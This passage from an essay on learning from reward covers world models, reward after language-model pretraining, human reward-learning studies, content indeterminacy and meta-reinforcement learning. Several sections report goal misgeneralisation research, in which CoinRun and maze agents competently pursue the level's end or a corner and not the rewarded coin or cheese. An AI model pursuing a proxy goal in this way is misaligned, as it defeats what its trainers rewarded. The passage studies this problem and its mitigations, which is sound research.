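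Prediction provides far more feedback than reward. If the rat has to predict its next camera image, it can compare every pixel with the real one at every step. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 98,304 bits. Most of these bits are easy to predict or useless for finding food, so the figure is a very generous upper limit on the useful feedback, but the difference between prediction and reward is still very large.

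The gap depends on how often rewards come, though. If the rat received a reward after each correct turn, and could carry on after a wrong one, a single run would give it all 14 bits. The scarcity argument therefore applies mainly to agents that get no feedback until the end. But frequent, accurate rewards need a source, and the blind agent's came from a simulator that had the floor plan.

### What else enters the weights

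The calculation limits how much information the reward can carry, but the weights also take in information from the agent's observations. Under the kind of rule that connected the light unit to the lever, the reward is one number for the whole network, but which connections change depends on which units are active, and that depends on what the agent has observed. Two rats that receive the same series of rewards in differently painted mazes will therefore end up with different weights.

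*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a language model answers a maths problem k times and a program marks each answer right or wrong, all the useful information is in the reward. The marks carry at most k bits, and without them the answers contain nothing that would help the model improve. This seems right, because the model wrote the answers itself. But the rat's camera images come from the maze, so they can contain information the rat didn't already have.

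Temporal-difference learning uses such facts because it provides a target at every step, not only when a reward arrives. If the value of the thirteenth junction rises because the fourteenth already has a high value, the new value reflects the observed fact that the thirteenth leads to the fourteenth. This still requires a reward somewhere, as the maze without food showed.

Counting bits is also a poor way to measure structure. A telephone directory contains far more information than the rules of chess, but has less structure. The Sokoban network's method of extending a path by one square is compact, yet it works on any board. An agent might need fewer bits to learn that method than to memorise the solutions to a few hundred puzzles, though finding the method may still take a lot of trial and error.

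Even small amounts of information add up over a long training run. The blind agent trained for about 2 billion steps, so even if each reward had supplied only a hundredth of a bit, the total would have been 20 million bits. At one step per second, that training would have taken 63 years. Such scarce information makes learning slow, but not impossible. Reward is no help only when it carries no information about the matter in question, for example when two inner arrangements earn exactly the same reward in every situation the agent meets. Otherwise the dispute is about how much training it takes to learn from reward, and researchers can investigate that by adding prediction to an agent or taking it away.

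### Training with and without prediction

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent with a built-in world model. Dreamer compresses each observation into a code and predicts the next code from earlier ones and its own actions. Other parts of the network reconstruct the observation from the code and predict the reward. The policy learns from imagined 16-step sequences of codes. In the real environment, Dreamer chooses actions without looking ahead, so it uses its world model for training but not for planning as it acts.

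Dreamer normally learns its codes both by reconstructing observations and by predicting reward and value. Hafner and colleagues blocked one of these influences on the codes at a time, on 14 tasks. They found that Dreamer's performance depends mainly on reconstruction, whereas most earlier reinforcement learning programs relied on reward and value. The content of Dreamer's codes therefore seems to come more from how its surroundings look than from the reward it earned there.

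The result may reflect Dreamer's design more than the limits of reward. Its designers developed the agent with reconstruction in place, and removing a part that everything else depends on can do damage even if a different agent would never have needed it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) found a less one-sided contrast in an earlier version of the experiment. Blocking reward from influencing the codes improved performance in 15 Atari games, made no clear difference in 18, and reduced it in 22, so reward was contributing something useful in two-fifths of the games.

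The 2020 paper's explanation for the improvements is that codes not specific to past rewards may work better in new situations. This is plausible, because a rat that remembers only what has affected its food so far will have little information to use when someone moves the food.

The same paper describes another program, MuZero, that learns its model from value. Its designers supplied a component for the model and a way to plan with it, but reward-based training could train the model without reconstructing images. According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer now outperforms MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. This comparison concerns computational efficiency.

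Hafner and colleagues' most striking result is in the video game *Minecraft*, where a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, ending with a diamond. Rewards are sparse, and every game takes place in a new world. Every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of playing time, without human examples. Some of the algorithms the researchers ran for comparison got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. We can't tell whether those algorithms would have succeeded with more training. The lack of image prediction is also not their only difference from Dreamer.

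On a set of three-dimensional tasks that test memory and spatial reasoning, Dreamer did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents did after a billion, although those agents were not designed to learn from fewer frames.

Training on prediction produces states that track objects. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a probe on one simulator accounted for 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, whereas a probe on the raw pixels did worse than always guessing the average position. The near-perfect scores for the paddle are weaker evidence, because the raw pixels gave almost the same result.

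Zhang also pushed one simulator's internal activity along the directions that the probes had found, and its predictions changed more the harder he pushed. That would probably happen with almost any direction, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random ones, which Bush and colleagues did make for Sokoban. He also doesn't compare the simulators with agents trained only on reward, so his results don't show that prediction was necessary.

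### Letting reward choose what to predict

Dreamer's designers decided that it should predict its observations, whereas Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let training determine what their agents predicted. Each agent produced a policy and some additional predictions. A second network, the *meta-network*, was the agents' learning rule. It took in an agent's predictions and rewards and determined how the agent's policy and predictions should change.

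The process worked like this:

1. The meta-network started with random weights, so at first it was a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents learned by this rule, each in its own environment.
3. Oh and colleagues estimated how well the agents performed, and calculated how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would perform better.
4. They repeated this until the rule was good enough to train new agents in unfamiliar environments.

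A rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games also worked in two sets of games that Oh and colleagues had left out of the training. They then added those games and tested the new rule on others, including Sokoban. Across several benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones. Lehman (2025) notes in *AI that develops its own algorithms* that performance improved with the number of different training environments.

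The predictions identified important upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how uncertain the agent's policy would later be. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), reported a learned rule that produced its own alternative to value functions.

This partly answers the scarcity argument. Reward only had to lead the meta-network to a good set of predictions. Those predictions then gave every later agent something to learn from at each step, so reward didn't have to provide all the information. This is closest to the outer-selection reading of "reward alone", although Oh and colleagues calculated a direction of improvement, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations arising by chance.

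But the designers decided that the agents would make extra predictions, and how many, so the agents did not invent the practice of predicting. The predictions that Oh and colleagues describe also concern rewards and the agent's own policy, not walls or boxes, though they could help an agent learn what is in front of it. And the search needed the combined experience of a large population of agents, so the total experience required includes what they gathered before the new agent's training began.

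### Reward after pretraining

Engineers train language models mostly by means other than reward. They first *pretrain* a model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Afterwards they may reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

Training a language model on reward from the start would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model with random weights would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, the first reward would take about 300 million years. Rewarding each correct token separately would reduce the number of attempts to a few hundred thousand, but the trainer would already need the correct text and could train the model on it directly.

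Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates how little information reward provides after pretraining. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek also trained with reward after pretraining, made 5.3 million attempts. At the same rate, its rewards would fit into under 0.7 megabytes, which is smaller than most phone photos.

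Pretraining works on a different scale from reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and learned from about 10¹³ tokens, which gives it roughly 3 bits of storage per token.

If reward contributes so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing a model's weights and using reward to train only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. Even the smallest adapter they tried, with about 3 million parameters, matched the results of training the whole model.

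Morris and colleagues went much further and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers control how far the model's existing weights shift in certain fixed directions. Rewarding correct answers raised the score of a model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on a set of maths word problems. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to store many irrelevant details, such as the solution's phrasing, because nothing marks which details matter.

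The size of the improvement is uncertain. Another table in the paper, which takes its baselines from a different study, puts the untrained model at 88.2% on the same kind of problem, which would leave much less room for reward to help. That table's results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six tests, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the model with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) scored 50.1%, and the model with all 7.6 billion parameters trained scored 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that full training did.

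Twenty-six bytes are too few to encode how to do algebra, let alone the English language, so the model must have acquired nearly everything it needed in pretraining, and reward must have made it use this more reliably. Morris and colleagues add that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that models from another family needed larger changes. They also cite research finding that reward generally amplifies a model's existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

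That last claim depends on what counts as already having an ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.5. It solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now regularly solves a problem it hardly ever solved before. One could call this selecting an old ability or creating a new one, and the model can do the same things either way.

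The same question applies to Thinking Machines' models. During training with reward, their answers grew longer, and they began to backtrack and check their work. They may have occasionally done these things before, since people sometimes do them in writing.

The July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that a model learns more from a reward that only marks success than from imitating its own successful answers, even though imitation provides more information per token. It also reports that reward can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the few bits in a reward all bear on the task, whereas most of what a model learns by imitation concerns which word tends to come next.

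The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the trainers want, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the reward then strengthens too. Still, the main idea fits Morris and colleagues' results and explains why reward works so much better after pretraining. A few relevant bits are enough to adjust a model that is already close to a solution. According to the essay, an agent that starts from nothing has to learn everything from reward and may get stuck, because a bad policy leads to uninformative experience, which keeps the policy bad.

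The essay concludes that reward "cannot" teach a language from scratch, but its argument supports only the claim that this would take far too long with rewards like these. Language models are little evidence for or against premise 3, since engineers never tried using reward to teach them what they had already learned from text.

### What people learn from reward

Psychologists often model human learning with the same kind of rule as the artificial rat's, in which each reward slightly adjusts a stored value. Two recent studies cast doubt on whether people really learn this way, and so on whether human cognition is good evidence for what gradual learning from reward can achieve.

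*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven data sets from 594 people. In the main task, participants learned by trial and error which of three actions went with each picture or other stimulus, with two to six stimuli to learn at a time. They could remember what had worked for two or three stimuli, but six were too many for working memory to hold, so a slower kind of learning should have become visible.

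Collins examined which wrong actions people chose. Someone who learns gradually from reward should avoid actions that have repeatedly failed, so when they make an error, they should tend to choose the wrong action they have tried less often. Participants did this when there were few stimuli, but the tendency vanished with six stimuli in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, people late in learning even preferred the mistake they had made more often.

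The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit process that ignores whether an action succeeds. If a participant responds to a triangle with the wrong action, the habit process strengthens the connection between the triangle and that action just as it would if the action had been right. By itself, this process performed at chance in Collins's simulations. But working memory makes correct actions more common, and the habit process then strengthens whatever the person does most. Together, the two processes look much like gradual learning from reward, although neither of them learns that way.

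Collins found the same pattern in a version of the task where feedback was sometimes misleading, but with only 34 participants. Her conclusion applies only to simple tasks of this kind. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examined a task in which one choice leads to another and found evidence that people do use model-free reinforcement learning, alongside planning over sequences of actions.

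Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, approached the question with much more data. In their task, 862 people repeatedly chose between four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and the values drifted over time. Eckstein and colleagues then tested how well different models could predict the choices of people whose data they had not used to fit the models:

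| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Best standard reinforcement learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but with any learning rule | 60.8% |
| Recurrent network | 68.3% |

The most important result is in the third row. This model stored one value for each option, like the standard model, but used neural networks to learn the best way to update those values. It did no better than the standard model, and the rule it learned was almost the same. The standard model's weakness is therefore what it stores, not how it updates the stored values. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that a good model needs separate, flexible memories that can keep a richer record of the past.

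*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a later analysis of these choices, suggests that people may replace the value of the option they chose with its latest reward. The standard model adjusts that value gradually, so if an option valued at 50 gives 80 points, its value might rise to 59. In this analysis, it rises to 80, as if the person remembered the latest result and forgot the earlier ones. The values of the options they did not choose still change gradually, moving towards an average of recent rewards.

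Eckstein and colleagues' participants still clearly used their rewards, since they earned far more than they would have by chance, but they seem to have used them largely as information to remember. They were adults who already had working memory, and the experiments can't show how they acquired it. An artificial rat trained by reward in thousands of mazes would also learn a new maze by remembering, and a psychologist who watched it only in the new maze would see no sign of the gradual learning that had built its memory.

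## Content: which of several coinciding features an agent represents

More training can make up for scarce reward, but it doesn't help when two internal arrangements earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the lamp above the artificial rat's lever hums whenever it is on. One rat could learn to press when it sees the light, and another when it hears the hum. Both press on the same trials and get the same food, so reward can't favour either policy. If a unit in a rat's network becomes active on those trials, its *content* (what it represents and how it represents that thing as being) might concern the light, the hum or both.

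### Flies and small dark things

Jerry Fodor named a version of this difficulty the *disjunction problem*. If the rat's light unit represents whatever activates it, for example, it can't misrepresent a glint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, by the same reasoning, someone who takes crumpled paper for a cat makes no mistake, because their "cat" state represents *cats or crumpled paper*. *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (2015) adds that the problem affects theories of mental representation in general, not only theories of perception.

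Fodor's example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. If all such things in its pond were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have fed the frog's ancestors equally well. Fodor argues that natural selection therefore does not determine which of the two the frog's detector represents. If the frog snaps at a passing pellet, it has made an error if its detector represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

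Reward has the same limitation as natural selection here. But with artificial agents, researchers can separate two features that coincided in training and see which one the agent follows.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simple video game called CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right.

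Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents saw only pixels, and their only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place within the agents' reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

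An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent with standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

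The end of a level has several features of its own, including a wall. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through this wall, the agents went through and kept moving right all 114 times they reached it. Their policy therefore seems to have followed a direction rather than the wall. But the agents' value estimates were highest just before the wall. In a test on 950 images from different stages of levels, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to these estimates. The policy and the value estimate shared most of one network and learned from the same reward, yet they came to depend on different features.

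### When the features separate in 2% of levels

Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of training levels and at the far end in the rest. An agent that always finds the coin earns 10 per level. An agent that always runs to the end earns, at worst,

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8

so tracking the wrong feature costs it at most 2% of its reward. If it picks up 59% of the moved coins by accident, the cost is only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%.

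Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If at most a fraction ε of levels separate the features, training may stop at a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong one.

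The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a policy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to make Langosco and colleagues' agents much more likely to go for it. This is less surprising given that 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels to learn from. Missing the coin in those levels lowers an agent's average reward only slightly, but the agent loses the whole reward for each level in which it misses.

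In other tasks, the coinciding features had to be separated more often during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough for the mouse to head for the cheese.

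Results improved when a program selected the training levels, favouring those where the agent's reward fell furthest short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets less reward than it could in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the program gives it more of those mazes. The most advanced version worked in all three environments tested, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the features. However, it relied on knowing the best possible score for each level, and versions that had to estimate this from experience did worse.

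Variation can also help without separating the features completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere, although every coin in its training had been towards the right. Variation helped less when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze. Their agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

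Varied training is therefore a good reply to the problem, but it separates only the features that vary. If every coin in training was yellow, an agent that finds coins anywhere may still be looking for yellow things.

### Colour, shape and the order of training

When reward doesn't distinguish between two features, the network's design and earlier training may determine which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which shared the original target's colour but not its shape, in 89% of 102 trials.

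Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in similar mazes. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects that often included new colours and shapes. The agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour. The two studies used different networks and objects, so there is probably no general rule about which feature agents rely on.

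Each agent's choices were consistent, even though reward had never constrained them. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Earlier training also affected the choices. An agent that first learned to pursue one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even if the second didn't share them.

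Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history, a result a behaviourist might welcome. But their model, partly inspired by psychologists' theories of associative learning, also needs numbers for how readily the network learns each feature and how often it confuses one with another. The history of reward doesn't contain these numbers, so Brown and Young had to fit them to the behaviour of trained agents.

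### A shared code that also works on noise

An observer can also credit agents with concepts they don't have. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied two networks that learned to communicate about photographs. The Sender saw two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, with one marked as the target. It sent one of 100 symbols to the Receiver, which saw the photographs in random order and had to choose the target. Both networks received a reward of 1 if the Receiver chose correctly, and had no other training signal.

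In one version of the game, both agents saw the same two pictures. In the other, the Receiver saw a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should have encouraged symbols that meant *beaver* or *bayonet*. Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested both kinds of agent with random noise instead of pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Trained with | Tested with same pictures | Tested with different pictures | Tested with noise |
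|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents can't have been naming objects, because noise contains none. Their symbols seem to have marked a comparison between the two inputs. When the researchers made the other noise pattern the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs.

The agents' internal activity fits this explanation. After successful training with the same pictures, the similarities between pictures in the two agents' representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the similarities in the input. The Sender represented two avocados that were alike in the input as dissimilar, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical.

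Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any information at the level of concepts. This goes slightly too far for the agents trained with different pictures. They scored 83% on new pictures, so their symbols probably depended on something that photographs of the same kind of thing tend to share. But this need not be what makes something a beaver, and the agents may not have discovered it themselves, because their input came from a fixed vision network already trained to recognise objects. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies with such networks can relate the agents' language to their input, but not to how the agents perceive it.

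### One skull, two networks

In the experiments so far, a new input could reveal what an agent had learned. But two networks might give the same output for every possible input, so no new input could distinguish them. Block imagined such a case with his giant table of conversations, and Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a small example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

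Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that each take the coordinates of a point and output its colour, so one picture displays everything a network does. The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The second had the same layout but started with random weights, and was trained to copy the skull by supervised learning. The two networks draw effectively identical pictures.

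The networks are very different inside. In the first, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the second, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. It seems that only the first network represents the skull as symmetrical.

Neither network learned from reward, so the comparison doesn't show what reward tends to produce. But a reward that depended only on the picture would be the same for both networks.

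### Whether the content is missing or only uncertain

Teleological theories, including Dretske's, are attempts to determine content from what explains past success. A heart both pumps and thumps, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. CoinRun likewise rewards the agent for getting the coin, not for reaching the end of the level.

This still allows more than one answer because past success depended on a chain of causes. The frog ate because its detector responded to small, dark, moving things, and because those things were food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan thinks the detector represents frog food, since only food made snapping worthwhile. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, since the frog's eyes can't detect nutrition.

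In CoinRun, Millikan's approach suggests that the state driving the agent to the right means something like *coin this way*, so an agent that runs past a moved coin is mistaken. Neander's approach suggests that the state represents the right-hand end of the level, so the agent is correct about where that is but no longer gets a reward for going there.

Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan fits this case well. He imagines creatures called kimu, whose liking for red leads them to climb a hill every dawn. The habit survives because it keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their response to red means *fewer predators this way*, though the kimu may know nothing about predators and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by them. Langosco and colleagues' agents were equally indifferent to the coin. Neander's approach therefore better explains what these agents represented,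 while Millikan's helps explain why training produced the state.

The problem extends beyond learning from reward. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. It argues that if such content is indeterminate, the same may be true of many states in the human brain. In supervised learning, if every coin in a set of labelled pictures is next to a wall, a network can apply the label "coin" correctly every time by recognising walls. A network that predicts the next image may also fail to distinguish coins from walls, because a single state for "end of level" would be enough to predict both.

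If a representation must be able to be wrong, a state without a definite content can still qualify, because it can be wrong on every plausible account of its content. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither a fly, nor food, nor small and dark. If a fault in the CoinRun agent's network produced its end-of-level activity in the middle of a level, with no wall or coin nearby, the activity would also be wrong, whether it stood for the end, the wall or the coin.

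The problem therefore makes it uncertain what an agent represents, but doesn't show that the agent represents nothing. It supports only a weaker form of premise 3, that reward may not determine exactly what an agent's representations are about. Some of this uncertainty is ordinary ignorance, which Langosco and colleagues reduced by moving the coin. No experiment could separate having three sides from having three angles, but this limit applies to people as well as networks. The CoinRun agent's goal is also unclear because its policy followed a direction while its value estimates favoured the wall, so the agent as a whole may not have represented any single thing as its goal.

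## Interpretation: taking a thing as one kind rather than another

*Interpretation* is taking a stimulus as one kind of thing rather than another, in a way that depends on the agent's other states. Critics of behaviourism had this ability in mind. It requires more than representation, because an agent can represent something and still have only one way of responding to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a person who thinks something is a wallet reaches for it, and one who thinks it is a walrus backs away. If two people on a beach react in these ways to the same dark shape, the shape can't explain the difference.

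### Four tests

This definition suggests four things to look for in a reward-trained agent:

- **Context:** it treats the same stimulus differently depending on its other states.
- **Reclassification:** it can start treating a stimulus in a new way before it gets any reward for doing so.
- **Recombination:** it can deal with familiar elements in arrangements it has never met.
- **Independence:** the process can run when the stimulus is absent.

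The diner who left the ice cream alone after hearing that the kitchen was serving potato passes the tests of context and reclassification. The scoop looked the same as it had the day before, and nobody had rewarded the diner for ignoring it. The diner would also understand "potato ice cream" on first hearing, and might later wonder what had really been on the plate.

None of these tests is enough by itself. A vending machine that charges two coins for a drink responds differently to the second coin because the first changed its internal state, and a clock runs without any stimulus. But the more of these tests an agent passes, the harder it is to describe the agent without saying what it takes things to be.

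### Two arms and a safe option

Suppose the artificial rat plays a fruit machine with two arms. In each game, either the left arm gives a pellet with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2, or the reverse. Both arrangements are equally likely, and nobody tells the rat which one it faces. The rat can also take a safe option that is always worth 0.6 of a pellet. At the start, each arm is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of a pellet.

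The rat pulls the left arm and gets nothing. If it adjusts only that arm's value, with a step size of 0.5, the value falls to 0.25 and the right arm's value stays at 0.5. The safe option now looks best, so the rat takes it.

A rat that reads the loss as evidence about the whole situation does something else. The loss is as informative as one of the unreliable lights in the T-maze, and raises the probability that the right arm is the good one from 0.5 to 0.8. That arm is now worth

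0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the rat pulls it. The right arm's value has gone up although the rat has never touched it, which is a small case of reclassification.

The same loss can mean something different after a run of wins. If the left arm had first rewarded the rat three times in a row, the odds that it was the good arm would have been 64 to 1, and the loss would only reduce them to 16 to 1. The left arm would still be worth about 0.76, so the rat should treat this loss as bad luck and stay, whereas it should have treated a loss on the first pull as a reason to switch.

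Trying an arm at the start earns the rat 0.1 less on average than the safe option, but the information it gains makes each later pull worth at least 0.08 more than the safe option. Exploring therefore increases the rat's expected total reward as long as it has at least two more pulls.

A behaviourist could say that, over thousands of these games, "left, then nothing" has simply become a stimulus for pulling right. This may be true after one pull, but after 20 pulls there are about a trillion possible histories of choices and results. A rat that still plays well can't have practised them all, so it is probably keeping a running count, as it did with the lights.

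### Learning with frozen weights

Researchers can test whether a network makes this kind of inference by freezing its weights. Any change in its behaviour must then come from its activity, as *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out. If the network was trained with reward, it had no learning rule to imitate, so whatever rule it now follows emerged from the training.

The idea goes back at least to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016), which used a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train the weights of a recurrent network that then worked as a fast learner. The network's activity stored what it had learned about the current task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) adds that the fast learning procedure can be very different from the slow algorithm that trained it.

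*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to the brain. One of its tasks, which is very close to the rat's game, has two arms whose probabilities of reward always add up to 1, so evidence that one arm is worse is also evidence that the other is better. With its weights frozen, a network trained on such pairs found the better arm faster than a network trained on pairs with unrelated probabilities.

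They also trained networks on a task that researchers had given to monkeys. Either the left or the right target delivered juice, and the two occasionally swapped roles without warning. Once a monkey had found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other too. The networks' prediction errors showed the same pattern, so the networks had revised a target's value before getting any new reward from it.

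In another of their tasks, the networks' behaviour contradicted Thorndike's law of effect. The agent chooses between two actions, A and B. A usually leads to one situation and B to another, but one time in five each leads to the other's usual situation. If the agent chooses A, lands in B's usual situation and gets a reward there, the law predicts that A should become more likely. The networks instead became more likely to choose B, which is the better way to get back to where the reward was. The algorithm that trained them was model-free, yet their behaviour had the pattern that psychologists associate with using a model.

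These networks pass the tests of context and reclassification, though in tasks with very few elements. Training worked less well in a harder task, where the networks saw a new pair of unfamiliar images every six trials and only one image in each pair brought reward. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, but the successful ones learned to choose correctly after a single trial with a new pair, as monkeys do.

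### A tone with two meanings

In the two-arm game, the rat can infer which situation it is in from its own rewards. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested reclassification more strictly, with a task in which sounds alone could reveal the change.

A thirsty mouse gets water if it licks a spout when conditions are "safe", and nothing if it licks too early. Every 0.2 seconds it hears either a tone or silence. The tone always sounds once conditions are safe, but it also sounds by chance while they are unsafe. The probability of these false tones stays the same for a block of trials and then changes without notice. If it is 0.3, the probability of three false tones in a row is only 0.3³ ≈ 0.03. If it is 0.7, the probability of three in a row is 0.34, and it takes a run of about ten to bring that down to 0.03. The mouse should therefore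 treat three tones in a row as a signal to drink in the 0.3 block and as noise in the 0.7 block.

Experienced mice waited longer when false tones were common, and they adjusted on the first trial of a new block, before any success or failure could have revealed the change. Mice that were new to the changing blocks didn't do this, so the experienced ones must have learned it. Schwarcz and colleagues report that recurrent networks trained by reward also performed nearly as well as possible, and that their activity updated much as an ideal observer's beliefs would.

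The behaviourist can fairly reply that the real stimulus is the last several seconds of sound, and that the mice had often earned water by waiting longer amid frequent tones. The mice relied on past reward, without needing new reward, because they switched between two ways of responding that they had already learned from it. But the diner also relies on an old habit, leaving mashed potato alone. And the last several seconds of sound are ambiguous, since a long run of tones may mean that it is safe to drink or that false tones have become more common. The mouse has to weigh these explanations against each other.

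### Whether values need states first

Someone might grant all this and still deny that reward can be the source of interpretation, on the ground that learning from reward presupposes it:

1. Reward teaches an agent by changing the values of states and actions.
2. A value can attach only to a state or action that the agent already distinguishes from others.
3. Dividing the world into such states is already interpretation.

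Therefore, reward cannot be where interpretation comes from.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) gives the best illustration of the second step, although she draws a different conclusion. Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He chooses between single and double panes, and picks double because single panes are slightly worse for birds. A visible coating would protect birds much better. Hamza knows this, but he hasn't divided his options into coated and uncoated, so he may well end up with windows that birds fly into. The problem is his *state space*, the set of distinctions he uses to plan, rather than his values or beliefs.

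Aronowitz also argues that people's state spaces don't come only from what they currently find rewarding. Someone who has given up a religion may still plan lunch around the question "meat or dairy?" Language may matter too. In a study she describes, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. She concludes that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

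The argument works against a table, whose rows a designer has to supply, but less well against a network. A network that receives pixels assigns every image some value from the start, usually an inaccurate one, and the error used to correct that value also changes the layers that sort the images. The network therefore develops its categories and values together and does not need a finished set of categories to begin learning.

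Aronowitz accepts that reward can determine the state space of some artificial agents. Suppose we design three robots to work in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges, one finds its way out, and one removes obstacles. The trimmer has to distinguish hedges by height, while the one looking for the exit may need only a floor plan. A state space, or way of dividing up the maze, is worth the reward the robot can expect from the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the resources needed to use it.

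In the two-arm game, a rat that doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements can earn at most 6 pellets in ten turns, by taking the safe option. A rat that does can earn at least 0.5 + 9 × 0.68 = 6.62. The distinction is therefore worth making if it uses up less than 0.62 of a pellet. A designer could calculate this in advance, but training on reward can have a similar effect by strengthening whatever inner distinctions bring in more pellets.

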